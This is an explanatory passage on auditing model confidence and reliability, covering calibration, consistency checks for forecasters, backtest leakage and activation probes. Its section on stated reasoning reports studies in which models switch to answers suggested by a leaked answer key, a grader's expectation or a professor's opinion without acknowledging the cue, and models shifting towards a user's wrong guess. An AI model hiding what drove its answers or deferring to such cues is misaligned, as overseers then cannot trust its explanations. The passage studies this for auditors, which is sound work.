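Recalibrating to majority labels can also do harm. In the paper's artificial example, people agreed on two groups of cases and split 70/30 on a third. Temperature scaling fitted to the majority labels lowered the ECE against those labels from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised the ECE against individual people's labels from 6.3% to 9.6%. The majority label for the divided group was always the same, so the fit favored high confidence on cases where the model should have been uncertain.

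Fitting the correction to individual votes avoids this, and even one randomly chosen vote per case is enough. The log-loss on a random vote has the same expected value as the log-loss on the full distribution, so their averages converge over many cases. Total variation distance doesn't have this property. With one vote per case, its expected value is lowest for a model that puts all its probability on the majority label, so an auditor should use it only when each case has many votes.

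On four benchmarks, the best correction fitted to the full distribution of votes gave an ECE, measured against individual labels, 55% to 87% lower than ordinary temperature scaling did. Two of the four, both collections of skin images, used simulated doctors' opinions, so the evidence from real disagreement comes from only the other two. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) applies the same idea to judge models, training them to predict how people's preferences divide rather than a single preferred answer.

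The auditor has to decide whether a case has one true answer before choosing a method. Hanada and Futami's correction assumes there is one and treats every dissenting vote as a possible mistake. If people genuinely disagree about what counts as abuse, the same calculation would count a minority's view as an error.

She also has to decide whose votes to collect. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of how people rate the severity of cyberbullying, points out that outside raters may judge a comment differently from the person it targets. A model can therefore match the raters' votes perfectly and still be wrong about how the targets would vote. Reproducing the distribution of votes keeps minority views in the result, but the paper acknowledges that doing so doesn't settle whose judgement should prevail.

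## Checks that need no correct answers

When nobody can grade an answer, for example because it concerns an event years away, an auditor can still catch some mistakes by comparing a model's answers with one another. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup but only a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. No team can win without getting through the group stage, so at least one figure is wrong.

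Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this reasoning into a general method. The auditor finds inputs whose true answers must satisfy a known relation, then tests whether the model's outputs satisfy it. A violation proves that the model is wrong about at least one input, but doesn't show which one.

### Violations in older models

The researchers began with chess, where programs play better than any person and nobody can reliably grade their evaluation of a single position. Leela Chess Zero rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board should not change its rating. In a test of 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

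They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced, to forecast future events. The table gives the share of tests with a strong violation, meaning one above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Different wordings of one question | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall, such as sports records | 42.0% | 16.0% |
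| Bayes' rule for two related events | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The rows are not comparable with each other. For negation, a violation is strong if the two probabilities add up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. For Bayes' rule, the researchers took the square root of the gap between the two sides of the equation, so a gap of just over 0.04 counted as strong.

Random variation between answers explained only a small part of the problem. When the researchers asked the same question four times in identical words, they found less than a fifth as many strong violations as when they varied the wording.

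In a test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail at first but changed its decision when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

### Turning a violation into a guaranteed loss

Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.60 and its negation a probability of 0.55. The two sum to 1.15 instead of 1. Someone who trusted both figures would pay 0.60 for a bet that pays 1 if the event happens, and 0.55 for a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so this person spends 1.15, gets back 1, and loses 0.15 whatever happens.

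A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss for whoever accepts them. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities are coherent, meaning that they could all belong to a single probability distribution, if and only if nobody can construct a Dutch book against them.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) used ten checks of this kind. The table shows four of them, each with an invented example of a violation and its size on the paper's common scale.

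| Check | Requirement | Violation | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 and 0.55 | 0.023 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 0.70 and 0.40 | 0.095 |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is no larger than P(A) or P(B), and no smaller than P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.70 for A, 0.40 for B, 0.55 for both | 0.023 |
| Conditional probability | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.60 for A, 0.50 for B given A, 0.45 for both | 0.024 |

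The common scale is the arbitrage measure. Imagine a market that opens with the model's probabilities as its prices. A trader who moves the price of an event from F to p earns log p − log F if the event happens and log(1 − p) − log(1 − F) if it doesn't. If the prices are coherent, no trader can be sure of a profit. If they are not, the arbitrage measure is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee. For an event with probability a and a negation with probability b, it is

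−2 log( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) ).

In the negation example, the trader moves the prices from 0.60 and 0.55 to 0.526 and 0.474, and earns 0.023 whether or not the event happens.

The logarithm gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. For example, 0.50 and 0.60 sum to 1.10, while 0.89 and 0.01 sum to 0.90, so both pairs miss 1 by 0.10. The arbitrage measure is 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second, because treating an 11% chance as 1% is a more serious mistake than treating a 50% chance as 60%.

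Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the measure is 0.01 or more. By this standard, o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check on 58% of questions from forecasting websites.

### Does consistency predict accuracy?

If consistent models also made more accurate forecasts, an auditor could compare models before any outcomes were known. Paleka and colleagues tested this by comparing the consistency of forecasters based on eight language models with their later Brier scores. They used questions from two forecasting websites and others that a language model had written from news articles. In the table, a positive correlation means forecasters with larger consistency violations had worse Brier scores.

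| Measure | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The combined checks predicted accuracy only slightly better than an ordinary knowledge test, so much of the correlation may arise because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate. A second measure of inconsistency, the number of standard deviations between the forecasts and coherent ones, did better, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. The conditional probability check did well on both sets of questions, but it was the best of ten checks on a small group of forecasters, so its correlation is probably too high.

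Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events, such as a stock's return the next day falling in a certain range. They calculated the largest profit per unit staked that a trader could guarantee using all 14 probabilities at once. (If a model gives an event a probability of 0.60 and its opposite 0.55, this profit is 0.15 / 2, or 0.075.) The profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Ranking the models by profit gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

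This result is encouraging, but it comes from one kind of question, on which the models were about equally accurate. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, and 32 of the 105 pairs of models differed clearly in accuracy, compared with 101 that differed clearly in coherence.

Coherence also depends on how the auditor asks the questions. GPT-OSS-120B's estimates were almost perfectly coherent when all 14 events were in one prompt, but not when each question was asked in a separate conversation. Adding an irrelevant remark to the prompt, such as a guess from someone who admitted to knowing little about forecasting, could increase incoherence about tenfold. An auditor should therefore ask each question separately if that is how people will use the model.

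### Making a model consistent

Repairing an inconsistency does not always make a forecast more accurate. Suppose a network gives an event a probability of 0.60 and its complement 0.55. Replacing these with the nearest pair that sums to 1, 0.525 and 0.475, lowers the sum of the two squared errors by 0.011 whether or not the event happens. But if the event happens, the squared error on the first probability rises from 0.16 to 0.23, which makes the forecast worse for a user who needs only that probability.

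In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tried several repairs on a forecaster that combined GPT-5.1 with web search. They had another model write questions related to each of 1,587 original questions, and measured accuracy only on the originals.

| Repair | Change in Brier score | Reduction in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest coherent probabilities | −2.8% | 100% |
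| Language model without special training | +4.0% | 100% |
| Language model trained to reconcile forecasts | −9.3% | 82–90% |

The second repair removed every measured violation but made the forecasts less accurate. The trained model did best because its input also included the reasoning behind each forecast. Without that reasoning, it improved the Brier score by only 2.7%. Platt scaling, which adjusts each probability separately, made both accuracy and consistency worse.

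Improving one kind of consistency can also harm another. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations of the negation check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those of the paraphrase check rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a small Qwen model on forecasting questions reduced its arbitrage violations by 15% overall but made it less consistent on the negation check. An auditor should therefore test a model on checks that its developers didn't train it on.

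### Coherent but wrong

A model that always answers 0.50 passes the negation check, because 0.50 + 0.50 = 1. It passes seven of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues used, including those for paraphrase and conjunction. It fails the conditional probability check, because 0.50 × 0.50 is 0.25, not 0.50. This may be one reason that check was a better guide to accuracy.

A model can pass any number of these checks and still give bad probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Her probabilities are coherent, since they are all 0 or 1 and fit a single possible future, but they are useless. The pneumonia network in the earlier sections also passes the negation check on every scan, because its probability of health is defined as one minus its probability of illness. Its scores were still 15 percentage points off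 at each hospital.

Some apparent violations are mistakes in the questions. For example, "more than half of senators will be women" and "less than half will be women" are not exact opposites, because the share could be exactly half. Language models often write the related questions, so the auditor should check a sample by hand before attributing a violation to the model being audited.

### Future events as a delayed answer key

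Consistency checks cannot measure calibration, because calibration compares probabilities with outcomes. For questions about the future, the auditor can record a model's probabilities now and grade them once the outcomes are known. The model cannot have seen the answers in its training data, because they do not exist yet. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark that continually adds new questions, uses only questions still open when a model submits its forecasts.

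The disadvantage is having to wait for outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes an early ranking about ten days after submission, based on questions generated from data such as share prices, and a full ranking after 50 days. Questions from forecasting sites and prediction markets can take much longer. ForecastBench put 90 of these to expert forecasters, and two years later 57 had resolved, according to *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post (Dominus, 2026). Even if all 57 had a forecast of 0.70, the observed frequency would have a standard error of 6 percentage points.

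Grading only questions that have already resolved can also bias the result. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 events a 30% chance of happening by 2030, and ten of them happen in the first year. Those ten questions resolve early as "yes", but none can resolve as "no" until 2030. An auditor who grades only the resolved questions would find that events with a 30% forecast happened 100% of the time. She should fix a date in advance and use only questions that will resolve by then, whatever the answer.

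To avoid waiting, many researchers use backtests, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened but are supposedly too recent for its training data. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several ways in which the answers can leak:

- **Training dates.** A model may know about events after its stated training cutoff, since later training can add newer information.
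- **Search results.** A search engine limited to old pages may return a page that someone has updated since. It may also rank old pages by what became important later.
- **The choice of question.** If someone asks in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, and the question has already been settled, the answer must be "no", because she would have turned 100 in 2026.

Auditors often look for leaked answers by comparing a model's results before and after its training cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this comparison is unreliable. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four still did significantly better on the older questions, which an auditor would normally attribute to leakage. But a model's training data is more informative about the period just after the cutoff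 than about later months, so accuracy falls with time even if nothing has leaked.

Equal results before and after the cutoff do not rule out a leak either. Zhang and Stadie recommend testing for a sudden change exactly at the cutoff, or comparing the model with a similar model that cannot have seen the answers.

### What forecasting tests report about calibration

The most prominent results concern accuracy. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The comparison relied on statistical extrapolation because the human forecasts dated from 2024, and it did not establish whether the systems were well calibrated.

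Some benchmarks test calibration. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) introduces one based on prediction markets, and *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports both the ECE and the Brier score.

Paleka and colleagues give an example in which the more useful forecaster has the higher ECE. One forecaster, predicting which of 100 cardinals will become pope, gives each a 1% chance and has an ECE of zero. Suppose a better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, one of whom wins, and divides the remaining 50% among the other 95. Her Brier score is better, at 0.0085 compared with 0.0099, but her ECE is about 0.01. That error may be due entirely to chance, because all 100 questions depend on one event. In a larger test, one election or economic crisis can also affect many answers, so an auditor should collect forecasts made at several times.

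A calibration result also depends on how the questions were selected. In one version of ForecastBench, half of the 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts. Dominus found that about half of the benchmark's market questions had a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1, so the outcome was nearly settled. Such questions can hide poor calibration on the rest, so the auditor should draw a separate reliability diagram for each type of question.

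A model can also make well-calibrated forecasts by copying a well-calibrated market. ForecastBench's main leaderboard allows models to use market prices. Dominus reports that the benchmark's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 0.50 scores 50. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they had been shown, and none did clearly better after a correction for the number of tests. An auditor who wants to test a model's own judgement should withhold the price and keep it out of the model's search results.

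### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

An auditor of an image classifier may have plenty of new inputs but no labels and no later outcomes to check predictions against. She can train several copies of the network from different random starting points and count how often they disagree on those inputs. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2022), Jiang and colleagues found that the disagreement rate between two such networks was often close to their error rate.

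The two rates are equal on average if the networks' votes are calibrated. Suppose 80% of the networks call each scan in a group "ill" and 20% call it "healthy". Two randomly chosen networks will disagree with probability

0.80 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.32.

If the votes are calibrated, 80% of these patients are ill. The probability that a patient is healthy and a randomly chosen network says "ill" is then 0.20 × 0.80, and the probability that a patient is ill and the network says "healthy" is 0.80 × 0.20. The total is again 0.32, so the auditor can estimate the error rate without labels.

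But if only 60% of the patients are ill, the networks will still disagree 32% of the time, and the error rate will be 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.60, or 44%. The method cannot test calibration because it assumes that the votes are calibrated, and testing that assumption on new data requires labels. Kirsch and Gal later found that the assumption can become less accurate as disagreement grows, which is when an auditor most needs the estimate.

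The method fails when all the networks share a shortcut. Suppose every network was trained on the same scans and learned to treat the text label from portable machines as a sign of pneumonia. A new hospital prints this label on every scan, so all the networks diagnose pneumonia in all 1,000 patients, but only 650 have it. The disagreement rate is zero, but the error rate is 35%. Training more networks on the same scans from different random starts would not help, because the label would still be in the training data. Repeated answers from one language model can contain the same misconception for a similar reason.

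The auditor could instead train one network on scans with the text label covered. At the new hospital, she could then first send a doctor the scans on which this network disagrees with the other networks, although the disagreement rate would no longer estimate the error rate.

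## Testing open-ended answers and their confidence for shortcuts

Suppose a user asks a language model for the capital of Australia and adds that she thinks it is Sydney. If the model answers "Sydney" in every sample only because of her remark, its sampled confidence is still 1. An auditor can detect the remark's influence by asking again without it.

A cue like this can change the answer or only the confidence. For example, a model might answer "Canberra" with a stated confidence of 0.70 when prompted for a decimal, but 90% when prompted for a percentage. A model can have either fault without the other, so the two faults need separate tests.

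### Building paired prompts

Paired prompts can test for shortcuts in text, much as painting over the marker did in the X-rays. The auditor writes two prompts that ask the same question but differ in one cue, such as the order of the options, the wording of the instruction, an opinion from the user, or a stray tag that labels one option as the answer. She also writes a control prompt with an equally long but uninformative addition, such as "I was talking about this with a friend", which serves the same purpose as the sham edit.

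Rewording is the riskiest change because it can change the question's meaning. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Calibration Is Not Enough* by varying only the instruction, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question".

### Deciding which changes should have no effect

Some cues are real evidence. Suppose a model gives option A a 70% chance of being right and options B, C and D 10% each. The user then mentions that a professor of the subject chose B. If such professors are right 80% of the time and their wrong answers are spread evenly over the other options, Bayes' rule raises B to 57% and lowers A to 33%, so the model should switch to B. If the model had started with 95% for A and split the rest evenly, B would reach only 17%, and the model should keep its answer.

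Choosing the professor's answer at random doesn't remove this difficulty. It makes the suggestion uninformative in the test, but nothing in the prompt indicates this, and a professor's opinion is usually informative outside the test.

The auditor therefore needs a rule that she can apply before she sees any results. A change should have no effect if it would tell a person who knows how the cue arose nothing about the right answer:

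P(answer is right | question, cue) = P(answer is right | question).

She applies the rule to each change and writes down what she expects.

| Change | Expected effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| Reversing the order of the options | None |
| Rewording the instruction | None |
| Adding a user's guess | None, or a limited shift towards the guess |
| Adding a document that contradicts the model | A shift that depends on how reliable the document is |
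| Asking about New Zealand instead of Australia | A different answer |

The last row is a check on the test itself, because a model that never changes its answer would pass every other row. Two people should fill in the table independently, and changes they disagree about should not count as failures.

Which row a cue belongs in can depend on the system's purpose. If the instructions tell a model to ignore users' guesses, a guess should have no effect. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), eight models answered a question and then received a document that contradicted them. In the condition that served as a benchmark for compliance, they adopted the document's answer 95% to 99% of the time. Developers would want a system to do this if it must answer from its documents, but not if it reads pages anybody can edit.

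### Measuring a shift without an answer key

The auditor samples perhaps 50 answers to each prompt and pools them. She then groups answers with the same meaning into semantic classes, without seeing which prompt each answer came from, so that the prompt can't influence her. The table shows the share of each class in an invented example.

| Prompt | Canberra | Sydney | Distance from the plain question |
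|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.80 | 0.20 | – |
| With a neutral remark | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| With the user's guess of Sydney | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

The distance is the total variation distance. Two batches of 50 answers to the same prompt would differ by about 0.06 on average, so the neutral remark had no detectable effect, while the user's guess clearly had one. In other cases, the auditor can find how large chance differences are by shuffling the answers between the two prompts many times and recalculating the distance each time.

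This test needs no correct answer, but chance differences inflate the average distance over many questions, just as they inflate the ECE. With ten answers per prompt, they would add about 0.14 on a question like this one. If the cue names an answer, she can instead average the change in that answer's share, which is +0.32 here. When the cue has no effect, that change is as likely to be negative as positive. She should still look at individual questions, because some models may move away from a suggestion. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) treats moving away as a separate outcome.

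Many studies compare only one answer per prompt, generated at a temperature of zero, so they miss smaller shifts in how often the model gives each answer. If the user's guess had lowered Canberra's share from 0.80 to 0.55, the single answer would probably still have been Canberra.

### Confidence that depends on the prompt

An auditor can test confidence alone by keeping the answer fixed and changing the text around it. Xia and colleagues tested ten confidence measures on 11 language models, using ten versions of the instruction. They compared only answers with the same meaning. On two datasets, SciQ and PopQA, the standard deviation of the confidence across versions averaged between 0.01 and 0.11, so most measures were fairly stable.

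Changing the request for confidence can have a larger effect. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) held the answers fixed and found that switching between equivalent requests changed the stated confidence enough to affect which answers passed a threshold.

Confidence based on token probabilities is also sensitive to the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, used five open models and four sets of questions. They calculated the geometric mean of each answer's token probabilities twice, once after the bare question and once after the prompt that had produced the answer. The average rose from 0.149 to 0.732, and the AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.568 to 0.757. The prompt therefore changed the ranking of the answers, so no simple rescaling could undo its effect. In 8 of the 20 combinations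 of model and dataset, whether token probability or stated confidence had the lower ECE depended on the prompt. A threshold set under one prompt may be wrong for another.

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have written it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) placed the same answer either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Models were usually more confident when the answer was in their own reply. For some wrong answers, confidence rose from near zero in the user's message to as high as 60% in the model's reply.

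### Confidence that ignores the answer

A confidence score may also depend on how easy the question is and not on the answer. To test this, the auditor keeps the question, replaces the model's answer with a wrong one, and asks for the confidence again. In this invented example, the average confidence falls only from 0.82 to 0.79.

| Questions | Confidence in the model's answer | Share right | Confidence in a wrong substitute |
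|---|---|---|---|
| 600 easy | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 250 medium | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 150 hard | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| All 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The ECE for the model's own answers is zero because question difficulty predicts how often the model is right. But the 30 wrong answers to easy questions have the same confidence, 0.95, as the 570 right ones. If a user pasted in only wrong answers, the average confidence would be 0.79. The scores also fail a consistency check, since the probabilities of two incompatible answers add up to 1.61.

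Xia and colleagues simulated an extreme version in which the chance of a right answer was spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, and the confidence equalled that chance whatever the answer was. The ECE was practically zero and the AUC was 0.83, but all of that AUC comes from comparing answers to different questions. For right and wrong answers to the same question, the AUC would be 0.5, so an auditor should also calculate the AUC within questions.

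They found the same pattern in practice with P(IK), the estimate of whether a model will answer a question correctly. Its ECE was only 0.06 on SciQ and 0.08 on PopQA, but it didn't change at all when the meaning of the answer changed. This is by design, since P(IK) is based only on the question, and the score can still help decide whether to attempt a question. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) also leaves out the answers deliberately. It asks a model how many of a set of questions it could get right, on the theory that answering them makes the model overconfident. Such a score is misleading when someone uses it to choose between answers.

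A model's stated confidence is supposed to depend on the particular answer it gives. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, tested whether it does by giving two models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, up to 30 different answers to the same question. For each answer, they recorded the probability of every confidence level the model could state. They then compared these distributions in pairs and found that most pairs were nearly identical, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence close to 0 on a scale that runs to about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap.

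Part of this result is harmless, since a model may be right to give two wrong answers the same low confidence. With four options, half of the six possible pairs contain two wrong answers. The researchers' cut-off of 0.1 for similar distributions is also lenient. Suppose a model outputs a confidence of 9 out of 9 with a probability of 90% for one answer and 60% for another, and otherwise outputs 5 out of 9. The divergence is only 0.063, although the average confidence falls from 0.96 to 0.82. A second test is more convincing. When Seo and colleagues replaced the answer with meaningless filler, the models in the published examples still gave mostly high confidence.

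The test resembles an older test for shortcuts. *Learning Shortcuts* (Bihani and Rayz, 2024) describes fact-checking models that did about as well when given only a claim as when also given the evidence for or against it.

Kim and Kang's experiment shows more precisely what affects a model's stated confidence. They supplied an answer and let the model write only the probability. Their controls included giving the model its own answer again and giving it the right answer to a different question.

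| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Right answer and another model's wrong answer | Right answer 0.056 higher on average |
| Two accepted forms of the same right answer | Standard form 0.114 higher on average |
| Model's own wrong answer and another model's wrong answer | Own answer 0.044 higher on average |
| Right answer to a different question | Average confidence of 0.183 |
| Model's own answer, supplied again | Change of at most 0.022 |

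The models' confidence depended partly on the answer, since it was very low when the answer didn't fit the question. But among answers that did fit, spelling affected confidence about twice as much as correctness did. The right answer got less confidence than the wrong one in 22% of pairs and the same in 46%. An auditor should therefore use plausible substitute answers, because obviously unsuitable ones would make the confidence look far more informative than it is.

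Confidence can also change sharply when an answer is replaced, but for the wrong reason. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) replaced wrong answers from a small Qwen model with either the right answer or another plausible wrong one. Both replacements lowered the model's confidence by similar amounts, so its confidence depended on whether the answer was the one it had chosen, but hardly on whether the answer was right.

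These substitution tests used models with at most nine billion parameters. There is less evidence about the largest models, but *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six of them on a single task, identifying a teenager's writing. The models' average stated confidence ranged from 62 to 88 out of 100. The correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.12 for Claude Fable 5, and it was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o. Confidence depended more on which model answered than on whether the answer was right. The task is unusual, so these models may do better on ordinary questions.

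### Cues that the stated reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning, which might reveal any shortcut they take. To test whether it does, researchers insert a cue, select the cases where the answer changes to match the cue, and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added misleading features to prompts, such as attributing an answer to an authority or arranging the answers in a pattern. These features changed the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning did not mention them. In 2025, Anthropic inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions for two reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

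Young repeated this design with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. The table covers the five hints that added text. The second column gives the share of answers that switched to the suggested option, calculated from the study's counts. The last two columns give the share of those switched answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint, according to two different graders.

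| Hint | Answers switched | Acknowledged (Claude Sonnet 4) | Acknowledged (phrase search and three judges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option before | 11% | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes it | 34% | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question lists it as the answer | 26% | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 47% | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A leaked answer key contains it | 54% | 79.4% | 88.4% |

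Young did not use a neutral hint as a control, so some answers may have switched by chance. Chance probably explains few of the switches, because about 3% of answers switched when the sixth hint only moved the suggested option to first place.

The graders disagree most about the professor cue. The phrase search counted any reasoning that mentioned the professor's belief, while Claude Sonnet 4 was asked to judge whether the conclusion depended on it. A model can mention the professor, give an unrelated argument and still reach the professor's answer. An auditor should therefore decide in advance whether to count any mention of the cue or only reasoning that gives the cue as a reason for the answer.

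Acknowledgement rates also vary between studies. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in Young's test, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his grader was more generous, and the model may have changed between the studies. So a rate from one experiment is a poor estimate of how often a model's explanations omit other cues.

The final reply leaves out more than the chain of thought before it does. Young (2026) searched both texts for words related to the hint in a second analysis of the same experiment, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*.

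| Words connected with the hint | Share of 10,506 cases |
|---|---|
| In the chain of thought and the final reply | 32.4% |
| Only in the chain of thought | 55.4% |
| Only in the final reply | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the replies would have missed the hint in about two thirds of these cases. With access to the chain of thought, they would have missed it in about 12%. The true figure could be lower, because the search misses paraphrases, or higher, because it counts common words such as "source" and "consistent", which can appear for other reasons.

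A cue can affect the reasoning without changing the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) inserted cues suggesting an answer into 100 examples. Of the 63 answers that didn't already match the cue, 58 switched. In the other 37 examples, the model had already given the suggested answer, but the cue still sharply reduced the number of reasoning steps that affected the outcome. Counting only switched answers therefore underestimates a cue's influence.

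Written reasoning, like a heat map, is most useful to an auditor for finding possible shortcuts to test. If the reasoning mentions a user's opinion, she can build paired prompts around that opinion. But an opinion may determine the answer without being mentioned, so an explanation that mentions no shortcut is weak evidence that the model didn't use one. Omitting a cue that affected the answer is a fault in the explanation even when the cue is legitimate evidence, as the professor's opinion may be, because the reader can't judge a reason that was left out.

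### Probes of internal activations

An auditor with access to a model's internal activations can train a probe on graded answers to predict whether a new answer is right. The probe may pick up information that doesn't appear in the model's output. For example, Moore and colleagues predicted people's uncertainty about general knowledge questions better from a model's activations than from its output probabilities. But their probes predicted human uncertainty, not correctness, and they trained and tested the probes on the same set of questions.

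Xia and colleagues tested SAPLMA, a probe that uses the activations at the end of an answer to predict whether the answer is correct. Its AUC was 0.75 on SciQ and 0.88 on PopQA, the highest on each dataset among the ten measures they tested. But P(IK), which reads only the question, reached 0.68 and 0.82, so the question alone was enough to achieve most of SAPLMA's improvement over the 0.5 expected from guessing.

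A probe can exploit topics in the same way. Suppose the training set contains 1,000 history questions, of which the model gets 90% right, and 1,000 mathematics questions, of which it gets 30% right. A probe that recognises only the topic would give every history answer a score of 0.90 and every mathematics answer 0.30. It would be perfectly calibrated on new questions from the same mixture, with an AUC of 0.81, but its AUC on mathematics questions alone would be 0.5. Format can have the same effect if a model does better on multiple-choice questions than on open ones.

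Simple rules are therefore a useful comparison. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compared two probes with a rule based on length, using two sets of inputs and five random starts. The rule did better in all 20 runs.

Auditors can also test a probe on examples with misleading surface features. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to recognise which capabilities a request calls for, such as looking something up or changing something outside the conversation. On ordinary requests, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B was right 94% of the time, compared with 83% to 86% for classifiers that used only the text. On 220 requests with misleading words, the probe's accuracy fell to 60% and the text classifiers' to between 36% and 39%. The probe had learned more than the wording, but much of its accuracy on ordinary requests still depended on the wording.

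Results on new datasets matter most to an auditor, who will rarely have graded answers for every topic. The activation-based classifier in the semantic entropy study did worse on new datasets, and Seo and colleagues later found a similar loss for stated confidence. They fine-tuned three models on trivia questions to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. The average AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.76 on trivia, but only from 0.51 to 0.66 on MMLU and from 0.51 to 0.58 on LogiQA, a set of logic problems.

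Fine-tuning could have looked more successful if judged by calibration error alone. Gemma's ECE on LogiQA fell from 0.39 to 0.12, mainly because the fine-tuned model was less overconfident overall, but its AUC was still only 0.58.

An auditor who wants to rely on a probe should hold whole topics and formats out of its training data and measure its AUC within each one. She should also run the substitution test on the probe. If a probe gives wrong and right answers to a question nearly the same score, it is mostly measuring the question's difficulty.
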